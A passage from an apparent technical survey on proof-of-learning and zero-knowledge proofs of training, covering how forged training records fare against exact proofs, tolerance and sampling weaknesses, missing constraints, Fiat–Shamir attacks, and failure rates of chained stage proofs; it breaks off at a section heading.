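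None of the seven forged records was designed to score well on this test. A forger could, for example, include stretches of real training between false jumps, as in blindfold top-Q, so that the verifier could recover good images from much of the record. Chang and colleagues did not test such a mixed record.

The method also only ranks competing records. If the real owner never comes forward, it will accept the best forgery. A customer checking a single hired trainer has no other record to compare, so they would need an absolute pass mark, which the method doesn't provide. Chang and colleagues say that the implementation still lacks a strict security proof. They also expect difficulties with large language models, because most trajectory matching methods are for images and the verifier's work grows with model size.

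### Replacing repetition with watermarks

*PoLO* (2025) checks watermarks instead of repeating training steps. The trainer divides the run into sections called shards and, at the end of each one, builds a watermark into the weights, a hidden pattern that its maker can later extract. Each watermark depends on the previous shard, so the watermarks form a chain. The verifier extracts the watermark, checks that it follows from the previous shard, and confirms that the model is still accurate enough.

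The known forgeries don't work against this scheme, because the verifier doesn't measure distances between checkpoints or select training steps to repeat. *PoLO* bases this claim on the scheme's design, not on an experimental comparison. A thief would try to build a chain of watermarked checkpoints around the stolen weights, so the scheme's security depends on how much computation that takes. A correct chain of watermarks also can't show that the weights in each shard came from the stated data and settings, whereas repeating training steps at least tested this directly.

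## Which forgeries does a sound proof of one training stage rule out?

Most repairs to PoL accept some error, leave some steps unchecked, or need an auditor who can see the data and redo the whole run. A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) has none of these limitations. It shows that every step of a run follows exactly from the step before, without revealing the weights or the data. However, the prover has to do far more computation than training takes.

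### What the proof establishes

The prover publishes commitments to the initial weights W₀, the dataset D, a random seed r and the final weights W_T. The number of steps, T, and the training rule are public. The prover then shows knowledge of values that match these commitments and satisfy two equations at every step t from 1 to T:

Bₜ = Sample(D, r, t)

(Wₜ, sₜ) = U(Wₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Sample uses the seed to pick the batch Bₜ from the data. U is the update rule with all its settings, such as the learning rate, and sₜ is any state the optimiser stores between steps. Both equations must hold exactly, so these conditions are called the exact relation below. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) similarly define a zkPoT as a proof that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset.

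The prover has to show that it knows the values, because a proof that they exist could be worthless. The Pedersen commitment, a common type, mixes the data with a random number, and for any other data, some random number would give the same commitment. Nobody can find that number in practice, but because it exists, suitable values always exist.

The proof does not hide the training method. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the public proof or the checking procedure essentially contains the method, which is often a trade secret.

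PoL needed a tolerance because processors round differently. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, which is about 2²⁵⁴ in several of the systems below. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order and on any chip, so the verifier can require exact equality, provided the training rule uses this arithmetic.

### How a training step becomes a set of equations

To turn fractions into whole numbers, the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 16, 0.3 becomes 5 and 0.7 becomes 11. Their product, 55, contains the scale twice, so the prover divides it by 16 and records the result, 3, and the remainder, 7:

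55 = 16 × 3 + 7

The 3 stands for 0.1875, while the true product is 0.21, but everyone who follows the rule gets the same 3. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale of 2¹⁶ with 32-bit numbers, which makes the rounding error much smaller.

The remainder must stay within a fixed range, here from −8 to 7. Otherwise, the prover could write 55 = 16 × 2 + 23 and use 2 as the quotient instead of 3. To enforce the range, the prover writes the numbers in binary and proves that every digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

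Sun and colleagues list the equations for a fully connected network, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In the table, Aᵢ₋₁ is the input to layer i, Wᵢ its weights and Zᵢ its output. L is the last layer and Y holds the correct answers. The symbol ∂ marks the gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The last row shows plain gradient descent.

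| Part of the step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | Zᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ Wᵢ |
| Error at the last layer | ∂Z_L = Z_L − Y |
| Backward pass | ∂Aᵢ = ∂Zᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ |
| Gradient for the weights | ∂Wᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ᵀ ∂Zᵢ |
| Update | new Wᵢ = Wᵢ − η ∂Wᵢ |

Between layers, the network applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The prover supplies a sign digit b for each number, which is 1 if the number is negative. After rescaling, the equations are Aᵢ = (1 − b)Zᵢ for the forward pass and ∂Zᵢ = (1 − b)∂Aᵢ for the backward pass. The prover can't choose b freely, because b is one of the binary digits of Zᵢ.

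Language models also use functions that are harder to write as equations, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handle these with lookup tables. A public table lists the function's output for every allowed input, and the prover shows that each secret input–output pair is a row of the table. To do this, the prover encodes each secret pair as a number sᵢ and each row as a number tⱼ, counts how often each row appears (mⱼ), and shows that

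Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

at a random value β. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that no choice of counts can match, except at a few unlucky values of β. Each table has 2¹⁶ rows, and Liao and colleagues split every softmax input into five parts to make it fit.

### How the verifier checks a matrix product without repeating it

Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications, but the sum-check protocol lets the verifier check the result with very little work. As a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

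The protocol first extends each matrix beyond its own rows and columns. If the rows of A are numbered 0 and 1, the formula

(1 − u) × (row 0) + u × (row 1)

gives the original rows at u = 0 and u = 1. It also gives a "row 2", which is (5, 6). The same formula for the columns of B gives a "column 3", which is (8, 10).

Suppose the verifier randomly picks row 2 and column 3. Extending C in both directions gives 100 at that position, which matches 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry of C, the extended value would be 106. One wrong entry changes the extended matrix almost everywhere, so checking a random position will almost certainly expose it.

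The verifier still has to confirm that the sum is 100, and with 1,024 columns it would have 1,024 terms. To avoid adding them up, the protocol extends the position within the sum as well. In the example, the terms are the values of

g(w) = (5 + w)(8 + 2w) = 40 + 18w + 2w²

at w = 0 and w = 1, which are 40 and 60. The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100. The verifier then picks a random w, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover only has to show that the extended A is 9 at (2, 4) and the extended B is 16 at (4, 3), since 9 × 16 = 144. The commitments to A and B let the prover do this without revealing the matrices, and zero-knowledge versions of the protocol hide these two values as well.

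A false g agrees with the true one at no more than two values of w. The verifier chooses w from about 2²⁵⁴ values, so a false g almost never passes the check. With 1,024 columns, the protocol needs ten such rounds, one for each binary digit of the column number.

The verifier does not have to be online, because the prover can calculate each random value as a hash of all the earlier messages. This makes the value unpredictable until those messages are final. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses these techniques to check language models and calculates a security level of about 127 bits. The probability that a cheating prover passes because of a lucky random value is below 1 in 2²⁰⁹. Most of the risk is that someone breaks the commitments, which would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

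### How one proof can cover many steps

A training run contains many matrix products of the same shape. Sun and colleagues stack them and check a random weighted sum of the whole stack. The order of the products in training doesn't matter for the check, because commitments already fix the values that link the layers and steps.

Stacking makes proofs much faster to generate and verify. For a network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images, a proof that followed the order of the computation took 49 seconds per step to generate. Stacking the layers within each step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps together reduced it to 0.84 seconds. Larger stacks did not reduce proving time further because they exceeded the GPU's memory. Verification kept getting faster, from 46 seconds per step without stacking to 0.19 seconds with 1,024 steps together. The prover has to keep the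 weights from every step in a stack until the proof is complete.

Even with stacking, the total size of the proofs and the time to verify them grow with the length of the run. Recursion removes this growth. After step 1, the prover proves that W₁ follows from W₀. After step 2, it proves that W₂ follows from W₁ and that the earlier proof passes verification. Each new proof covers the whole run so far, so the verifier needs only the last one.

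Proving that another proof passes takes a lot of computation. Folding reduces this by merging two statements into one of the same form, so the prover can postpone most of the checking until the end. *VeriSBOM* (2026) describes Nova as the first folding scheme. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses a later system, HyperNova, to prove which datasets a language model was trained on, and its proofs stay the same size however many steps they cover.

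Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed their system, Kaizen, to combine sum-check proofs recursively. They report that it is 43 times faster than general-purpose recursion and needs at least 224 times less memory. The prover doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 steps. Different machines can work on different pairs at the same time, whereas in a strictly sequential chain each proof has to be finished before the next can be started.

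### What researchers have proved so far

Early zkPoTs covered simple models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression model, which amounts to a single layer of weights. Other researchers have continued to work on models that aren't neural networks. *ZKBoost* (2026), for example, covers XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

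Sun and colleagues' system and Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, both prove full training steps, including the backward pass and the update, for networks with about 10 million weights. For the running example's 78,000 steps, proofs on Sun and colleagues' network would take about 19 hours to make and 4 hours to verify. Kaizen would take more than two years to prove the same number of steps, but the verifier would need only a fraction of a second. Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with convolutional layers, while Sun and colleagues tested only fully connected layers.

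Recent work on language models mostly covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Liao and colleagues prove training steps that use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Their proofs cover the forward pass, backward pass and update for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but not the choice of the batch. Each step has its own set of proofs, without recursion to combine them. Their tests used only one training example per step. If each step needed new commitments, 10,000 steps on the largest model would take about 93 days to prove and produce more than 2 terabytes of commitments.

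Akgül and colleagues also work with LoRA and cover more of the procedure. They prove that each example belongs to the committed dataset and that the batches respect stated quotas, such as how much medical text the model sees. They then combine everything into one final proof. But they accept each weight within a small tolerance, so they don't prove the exact relation.

The speed that Akgül and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with other results. They report 17 to 31 seconds for a step in a setup with batches of 64 and 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per sequence. Liao and colleagues needed 122 to 249 seconds for one example, not counting commitments. Akgül and colleagues estimate that the work grows with the number of trainable weights and the size of the attention calculations, but their estimate omits the multiplications by the frozen weights, which the prover still has to cover.

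Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it only proves how well a committed model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the resulting score. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so it doesn't show where the weights came from. Someone with stolen weights could produce an equally good proof, so the method rules out no forgeries of training records. Liang and colleagues also got their times by measuring separate operations on made-up numbers and adding the results, rather than by timing a complete proof.

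The table's figures for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen come from Liang and colleagues' paper. The original Kaizen preprint gave 22 minutes per step, a 1.36-megabyte proof and 0.10 seconds for verification.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
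| Sun and colleagues | Full training steps | Fully connected, 10 million weights | 0.86 s per step | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 s per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | Full training steps, with recursion | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 882 s per step, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB per run | 0.13 s per run |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA steps | Language models, 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments per step | 1.9–3.7 s per step |
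| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA steps within a tolerance, with recursion | Language models | 17–31 s per step | 4–6 MB per run | Under 0.2 s per run |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score only | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitments | 17–20 MB | Under 0.5 s |

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues consider training substantially harder to prove than inference, the use of a finished model, in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Proofs of inference have reached much larger models than proofs of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies them to DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest open models of its time, though its software runs on ordinary processors and still needs a lot of computation. *Sable* (2026) reports 92 seconds on one GPU for a sequence of about 4,000 tokens, with arithmetic that matches the real model bit for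 bit, but it doesn't yet have a zero-knowledge mode.

Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. At *Sable*'s rate, proving the forward passes for one trillion tokens would take about 700 years on one GPU, and the backward passes involve about twice as much computation.

Full training also changes every weight at every step, whereas *Sable* computes its commitment to the weights once, before any proofs, because a finished model stays the same. Liang and colleagues needed 206 seconds to commit to a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that speed, the commitments alone would take 43 days for 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. LoRA avoids most of this work because only the small matrices change, which helps explain why the proofs for the largest models cover fine-tuning and not training from scratch.

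### How the forgeries fare against the exact relation

A PoL verifier restarts from each logged checkpoint, so small errors don't add up from one checkpoint to the next. In the exact relation, each step's output weights are the next step's input weights, so a forger has no separate checkpoints to place.

The table takes each forgery in turn. It assumes a proof that covers every step, uses correct equations and has no tolerance.

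| Forgery | Weakness it exploits in PoL or its repairs | Constraint that rejects it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two genuine runs | The verifier may not repeat the jump between them | The jump must equal the computed update | Finding data that really produce the jump |
| Running training backwards | The tolerance accepts approximate solutions | Each step must lead exactly to the next weights | Exact solutions that end at a random-looking start |
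| Attack I: one altered batch | The result only has to come close to the stolen weights | Every weight must match | One or more batches that give an exact match |
| Attacks II and III: altered images with small gaps | The tolerance hides every gap | The gaps must equal the computed updates | Choosing initial weights close to the stolen ones, but not reaching the stolen ones |
| Infinitesimal update | The same tolerance, with a tiny learning rate | The gaps must equal the computed updates | A run that ends almost where it began |
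| Blindfold top-Q | The verifier repeats only the largest updates | The proof covers every update | The same trick, if a system proves only some of the steps |
| Shifting checkpoints after real steps | A tolerance relative to the size of the update | No shift is allowed | None with this method |
| Pull towards the stolen weights | The prover supplies the training program | The public rule fixes the loss | A verifier who accepts a rule without understanding it |
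| Reversed training record | The verifier looks only at statistics of the checkpoints | Each step must follow the update rule in the stated order | None with this method |

The change weakens the infinitesimal update attack most. In PoL, a smaller learning rate makes the forgery safer for the forger. Under the exact relation, the weights can move no further than the total length of all the updates, so a smaller learning rate requires more steps. Suppose that the stolen ResNet-20 is 71.4 from the random start and that gradients have a length of 8. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the forger would need 89,250 real steps even if every step pointed straight at the target, which is more than the 78,000 steps that honest training took.

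Rounding makes forgery even harder. A gradient of length 8 spread over 270,000 weights has a typical size of about 0.015 per weight, so a learning rate of 0.0001 would change a typical weight by 0.0000015. With Sun and colleagues' scale of 2¹⁶, the smallest possible change is 0.000015, so most of the updates would round to zero.

Attack II has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues reduced the length of the gradient to about 0.35, so a step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by only 0.035. A record of 1,000 steps could therefore cover a distance of at most 35, about half the reference distance. Nothing makes the updates point towards the stolen weights either, because the forger chose the images only to make the gradients small. Attack III also calculates all the gradients in a stretch at its first checkpoint, but the exact relation requires each gradient to be calculated at the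 current weights.

Blindfold top-Q fails because the verifier no longer selects which steps to check. The random weighted sum in a stacked proof includes every step, so one wrong number changes the total except with negligible probability. In the example with five real updates per epoch, 6,800 of the 7,800 updates in the record are false, and any one of them would be enough for rejection.

This protection depends on the system. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, VeriML, that proves only randomly chosen steps. Akgül and colleagues also offer a mode for training spread over many devices, in which each device proves only a small share of its steps. In both cases, an isolated false step could again go unnoticed.

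Sun and colleagues point out that PoL's threat model leaves out attackers willing to use more computation than training takes, for instance to plant a backdoor. The exact relation rejects a false step no matter how much computation went into making it.

A sound proof of one training stage can't reject a forged record that is valid. If a forger found real data and settings that lead from an acceptable starting point to the stolen weights, every equation would hold and the proof would pass. Whether anyone can do this with less computation than training is an open question, as it is in PoL.

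A rough count shows how hard it is for Attack I to match the target weights exactly. The altered batch has 393,216 pixel values of 8 bits each, or about 3.1 million bits in total. If each of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights can take 2¹⁶ values, together they have about 4.3 million bits. There are therefore far more possible models than possible batches, and a single step from a given start can reach only a minute fraction of those models. Two or more altered batches would have enough bits in principle, but the forger would still have to find batches that produce the match.

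As in PoL, the starting weights W₀ need a separate rule, or a thief could start from stolen weights. A zkPoT can replace PoL's statistical test with an equation that derives W₀ from the seed, provided the forger can't choose the seed freely.

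## How can a cryptographic training proof still accept a false step?

A sound training proof guarantees only that its equations hold. A false step can satisfy them if they allow some error, cover only part of the run or omit a necessary check. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the cryptography, including the hash function that usually supplies the verifier's random values.

### The gap between real training and provable arithmetic

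Developers train in floating-point arithmetic, where every number has its own scale, set by an exponent. Most proofs use whole numbers with a fixed scale, because a floating-point operation needs extra equations for its exponent and rounding. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares proving times for an already trained language model with 48 blocks of layers. Proving one block on one token took 95.46 seconds with whole numbers and would take an estimated 33.87 hours in floating point. Proving all 48 blocks in floating point would take about 67 days.

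The developer therefore has to adapt the training to the proof. *ZKBoost* redesigns the XGBoost algorithm to use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents values as whole numbers, and replaces its exponentials and logarithms with simpler approximations. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the floating-point version. But two models with similar accuracy can have different weights, and the proof covers only the weights from the fixed-point run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a similar gap in the safety checking of trained networks, where a guarantee about the full-precision output may not hold for the floating-point network that people run.

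A developer who has already trained in floating point can't just round the checkpoints and prove the steps between them. The rounded weights would differ slightly from the required values, so an exact proof would reject them. A proof needs some tolerance to accept such a run.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

The sum-check protocol normally requires exact equality at every random point. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which both parties use approximate arithmetic. The verifier accepts a difference of up to δ in the first round and halves this limit in each later round.

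Their theorem covers claims that are wrong by more than a larger amount, Δ. If the protocol has v rounds and uses polynomials of degree d, such a claim passes with a probability of at most

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here |S| is the number of random values the verifier can choose from, and c is about 2d if those values are complex numbers on the unit circle. The first term also applies to exact sum-check. The second comes from the tolerance and shrinks as δ gets smaller relative to Δ.

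The second term is necessary because a cheating prover can hide an error gradually. A false polynomial passes the exact protocol only if it agrees with the true one at the random point, but the approximate protocol only requires it to be close, and the prover can bring it closer in every round.

Suppose a claim is wrong by e, and the prover sends a polynomial that differs from the true one by e(1 + z)²/5. The verifier adds the polynomial's values at z = 0 and z = 1. The errors there are e/5 and 4e/5, which add to e, so the sum matches the false claim. At a random point on the unit circle, the error is at most 0.8e, and over many rounds it shrinks on average about fivefold per round. After 30 rounds, it would typically be about 10²¹ times smaller than e.

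The theorem accounts for such strategies but requires an extremely small tolerance. Bitan and colleagues give the example of checking that two lists of about a billion numbers have an inner product close to zero. To reject false claims at least half the time, δ must be 2¹¹¹ times smaller than Δ. To let through fewer than one in a billion, it must be about 2²²⁷ times smaller. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 bits of precision, so both parties would have to combine several machine words for each number.

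This protocol checks a single sum. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. It adapts GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that works backwards from a circuit's output to its input, using sum-check at each layer.

Their verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact output, which is the one that unlimited precision would give. It rejects any output that is wrong by more than Δ, except with a small probability that the parties choose in advance. If the error is between Δ₀ and Δ, the verifier may accept or reject. Because errors are measured from the exact output, these guarantees don't depend on a particular rounding rule.

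Das and colleagues stop permitted errors from adding up by calculating the thresholds backwards from the final check on the input. Each sum-check round accepts a discrepancy of up to 6Δ₀, and the verifier's rounding can hide another Δ₀. For any given Δ, they choose Δ₀ small enough that an error above Δ will almost certainly fail at least one check, even if a cheating prover uses the full allowance every time.

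The number of extra bits of precision grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. A ResNet-20 has 20 layers, so one training step has at least 40 layers, counting the backward pass, and 78,000 steps have more than 3 million. Even one extra bit per layer would make every number millions of bits long. The method is therefore better suited to a short computation, such as a single training step, than to a whole run in one circuit. The circuits also have no comparisons, so ReLU would need an approximation or a separate proof.

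### Can permitted errors add up?

Both theorems limit the total error by analysing the whole protocol. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) proved that a simpler design, which only checks that each layer is correct to within δ, does not guarantee a nearly correct final output.

The proof adds extra channels to a network. These normally carry only zeros, so the altered network gives exactly the same outputs as the original and would pass any test of its behaviour. During verification, the prover puts a small error into one of these channels at the first layer. The prover computes all the later layers correctly, but they amplify the error, and the last one adds it to the output.

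In Zamir's numerical example, the network has 20 layers and the tolerance is 0.001. An error of 0.001 doubles 18 times and reaches about 262. The last layer multiplies it by a weight of about 0.15, which shifts the output by about 40. If outputs lie between −20 and 20, the prover can turn any output into any other using only weights of ordinary size.

This theorem is about inference, but a tolerance on each training step creates a similar weakness. Akgül and colleagues accept small differences in each weight to allow for rounding and their approximation of softmax. A forger could use this tolerance to repeat the infinitesimal update attack with a proof attached to each step.

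A rough estimate suggests that even a very small tolerance could be enough for a forgery. For ResNet-20, the reference distance of 71.4 is a typical difference of 0.14 per weight. If the proof allowed an error of one unit per step at a scale of 2¹⁶, or about 0.000015, the forger could cover that difference in about 9,000 steps. Some weights would have further to go, and nobody has tested the attack on a real proof system. Generating 9,000 proofs would also take far more computation than training the model, but the finished proof would still describe training that never produced those weights.

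### Proving only some of the steps

Proving every step takes so much computation that a training proof might cover only a sample of steps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar approach for finished models. The prover commits to the values inside the network, and the verifier checks only selected paths through it. This avoids a full proof, but the security depends partly on how neural networks behave.

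Suppose that a training run has T steps, one of them is false, and the verifier asks for exact proofs of m steps chosen at random. The chance of missing the false step is

1 − m/T

The chance that all b false steps go unnoticed is approximately (1 − m/T)ᵇ when b is much smaller than T. The table shows this chance for a run of 78,000 steps.

| Share of steps proved | 1 false step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
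|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |

Checking a sample of the steps works well against a trainer who skips much of the work, but it can miss a forgery that contains only one false step. When a forger splices two genuine runs together, only the jump between them is false. If the verifier demanded proofs for a random 10% of the steps, this forgery would pass nine times out of ten.

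The figures assume that the prover can't predict the sample. A prover who knows the sample in advance can compute those steps honestly and fake all the others, as in blindfold top-Q, and the verifier will then always miss the fraud. The prover must therefore commit to the whole run before learning which steps to prove.

Some systems would choose the sample by hashing the commitment, so that no verifier has to take part. The forger can then make as many attempts as their computing power allows, because a commitment usually includes a random number, and changing it changes the hash and therefore the sample. Bitan and colleagues call this a grinding attack. With 1,000 false steps and 1% of the run proved, the forger would need about 25,000 attempts to find a sample that misses them all, which should take a computer a few seconds. With 10% proved, it would take about 10⁴⁶ attempts, which is infeasible.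 But a single false step would still escape on the first or second attempt.

A safer method is for the verifier to choose the sample after receiving the commitment, or for both parties to use a public source of randomness that neither can influence. Either approach prevents repeated attempts, but the probabilities in the table still apply.

### How a missing constraint admits a false value

A proof can cover every step and still accept a false one if its equations don't fully determine the result. This commonly happens with rounding. In the earlier example, the prover divides 55 by a scale of 16 and records a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 7. One range check limits the remainder to values from −8 to 7, but the quotient needs a limit too.

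A proof can accept a false step because proof systems calculate modulo a prime. If the prime is 101, for example, numbers start again from 0 after 100. Suppose a step divides 55 by 16, which gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 7. A dishonest prover could instead claim a quotient of 35 and a remainder of 0. Since 16 × 35 is 560, which equals 55 modulo 101, the equation holds, and the remainder passes its range check. A second range check that allows only quotients from 0 to 5 would reject the false quotient.

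Leaving out the check on the remainder is worse, because the prover can choose any quotient and adjust the remainder to fit. In a training step, the quotient may be the amount by which a weight changes. A forger could set it to the difference between the current weight and the stolen one, and go from a random start to the stolen model in a single step. The cryptographic proof would still be sound, but only for equations that no longer describe training.

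A proof of ReLU can fail in a similar way. The proof calculates the output as (1 − b)z, where b should be 1 if z is negative and 0 otherwise. For z = −5, the correct output is 0. If the proof doesn't check that b matches the sign of z, the prover can choose b = 0 and get −5. If it also doesn't check that b is 0 or 1, the prover can choose b = 3 and get 10.

Attackers have exploited missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions and bypass verification entirely, according to *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

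The same error can occur in many places in a machine-learning proof. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, uses several number formats to prove language-model inference. One covers values from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.00003, and another covers −8 to 8 in steps of about 0.0005. Each conversion between formats needs its own range check.

These checks also slow the prover down, which gives developers a reason to remove them. Xue and colleagues studied proofs of inference generated by two widely used tools, ezkl and zkml. Both tools build each operation from a template that contains every check the operation might need on its own. Some checks become redundant when operations are connected, for example because the next layer already imposes a tighter limit on the same number.

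It can be hard to tell which checks are safe to remove. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and also limits x and y to values from 0 to 10. Either limit alone could be removed, because it follows from the equation and the other limit. But removing both would allow x = −50 and y = 60.

Xue and colleagues built a program that records which constraints establish each fact about a number. It removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still establish everything it enforced, and it rejects circular arguments like the one about x and y. On average, the program removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%. The largest reductions were 48.7% and 72.8%, respectively. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints.

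The smaller circuit accepts exactly the same values as the original, so if the original lacked a necessary check, the smaller one will too. The tests covered only inference, so the savings for training are unknown, although training circuits use many of the same rounding and ReLU operations.

### Replacing the verifier's random choices with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir transformation, the usual way to do without a live verifier, gets each random value by hashing the earlier messages. Security calculations usually treat the hash function as if it returned truly random values.

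Even under that assumption, the prover can try different messages until one produces a lucky hash. Exact sum-check resists this because lucky values are very rare, but approximate sum-check is much more vulnerable. In the example with a billion numbers, Bitan and colleagues' bound for a single round implies that 128-bit security would require about 7,700 extra bits of precision, compared with 111 or 227 for a live verifier with more modest goals. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would achieve the same security without the extra precision.

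A more fundamental problem is that a real hash function is a public program, so both the prover and the computation being proved can run it. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this to prove false statements in protocols based on GKR. Fenzi (2026) explains in *How to prove more false statements* that earlier failures of this kind involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail, whereas people use GKR-based protocols in practice.

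The attacker designs a circuit that calculates the Fiat–Shamir hash. The circuit can then compute which random point the verifier will test and produce a false result that passes the test at that point. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can build the new one into the circuit.

The attack uses an ordinary protocol but requires an unusual circuit. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the situation "still highly contrived", but adds that the result rules out a general security proof for Fiat–Shamir. The cryptographer Gjøsteen (2025), in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, considers circuits probably safe if their designers chose them independently of the hash function.

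A training proof is safer from this attack if its training rule is fixed and public, because the prover can't redesign the circuit. Kaizen, for example, uses a GKR-style protocol, but its circuit follows the steps of gradient descent, so the 2025 attack does not carry over directly. The danger is greater if the prover supplies the training program and software converts it into equations. Fenzi extended the attack to systems of this type, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora, when the conversion software is flexible enough.

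Fenzi also proved that a simple change protects against the extended attack. The first hash covers the equations that the software generates as well as the program itself. The system is then as secure as one in which the prover supplies the equations directly, so the change doesn't repair a protocol that was already insecure for equations supplied that way.

Another proposal is to allow only circuits that can't calculate the Fiat–Shamir hash function. This would be difficult for recursive training proofs, because the circuit has to verify an earlier proof, and verification includes calculating those hashes. These systems have to rely on a circuit that the prover didn't choose.

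A proof can also avoid Fiat–Shamir by having a live verifier choose the random values, but the verifier must then take part in every proof. Das and colleagues need only one message in each direction, using private information retrieval, which looks up a database entry without revealing which one. However, the verifier keeps its random choices secret, so the exchange doesn't produce a proof that anyone can check later.

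Ordinary programming errors can also break Fiat–Shamir. In one deployed verifier, the final random value didn't depend on some parts of the proof it was supposed to test, so a dishonest prover could adjust those parts afterwards and prove a false statement. Auditors found the error, and the developers fixed it. The draft specification *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) sets out how to encode messages for hashing and turn the hash into random values. A common standard should make such mistakes less likely, but it can't prevent the GKR attack, which works even when the software applies the hash correctly.

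## What happens to errors when stage proofs are chained?

Developers usually train a large model in stages. They may train a base model on a huge dataset, continue on more specialised data and then fine-tune the result. Different companies may carry out different stages. A proof of one stage shows at most that the stage's final weights follow from its initial ones. To trace the finished model back to a random initialisation, a verifier needs a proof for every stage and a reason to believe that each later stage started from the previous stage's final weights.

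PoL already requires a prover who starts from existing weights to supply an earlier, published record for those weights. If that record also starts from existing weights, it needs an earlier record too, and so on back to a random initialization. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a list of the records that have passed. When a new model builds on one of them, the verifier looks it up instead of checking it again.

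### Honest chains that fail

Hardware noise will sometimes push an honest record past the tolerance. Let pⱼ be the chance that an honest record of stage j passes. If the stages pass or fail independently, a chain of R stages passes with probability

p₁ · p₂ · … · p_R

If each of ten honest stages has an independent 95% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the verifier would reject about four in ten completely honest histories.

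| Chance that each honest stage passes | 3 stages | 10 stages | 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Jia and colleagues identified this as a limit on very long chains, such as those created when developers adapt a model to one new task after another. They left the question to future work because they had no working chains to measure.

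The same multiplication happens within a stage, because one failed check rejects the whole record. An honest 200-epoch record with Q = 1 involves 200 checks, so it passes 95% of the time only if each check fails no more than about once in 3,900 times.

Assuming independence probably makes the problem look worse than it is. If the verifier's GPU produces larger errors than expected, several stages are likely to fail together. If all ten stages always passed or failed together, the chain would pass 95% of the time. The verifier's list also helps, because an old stage doesn't have to pass again whenever someone builds on it. A looser tolerance would raise every pⱼ but also make forgery easier.

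### One weak stage is enough

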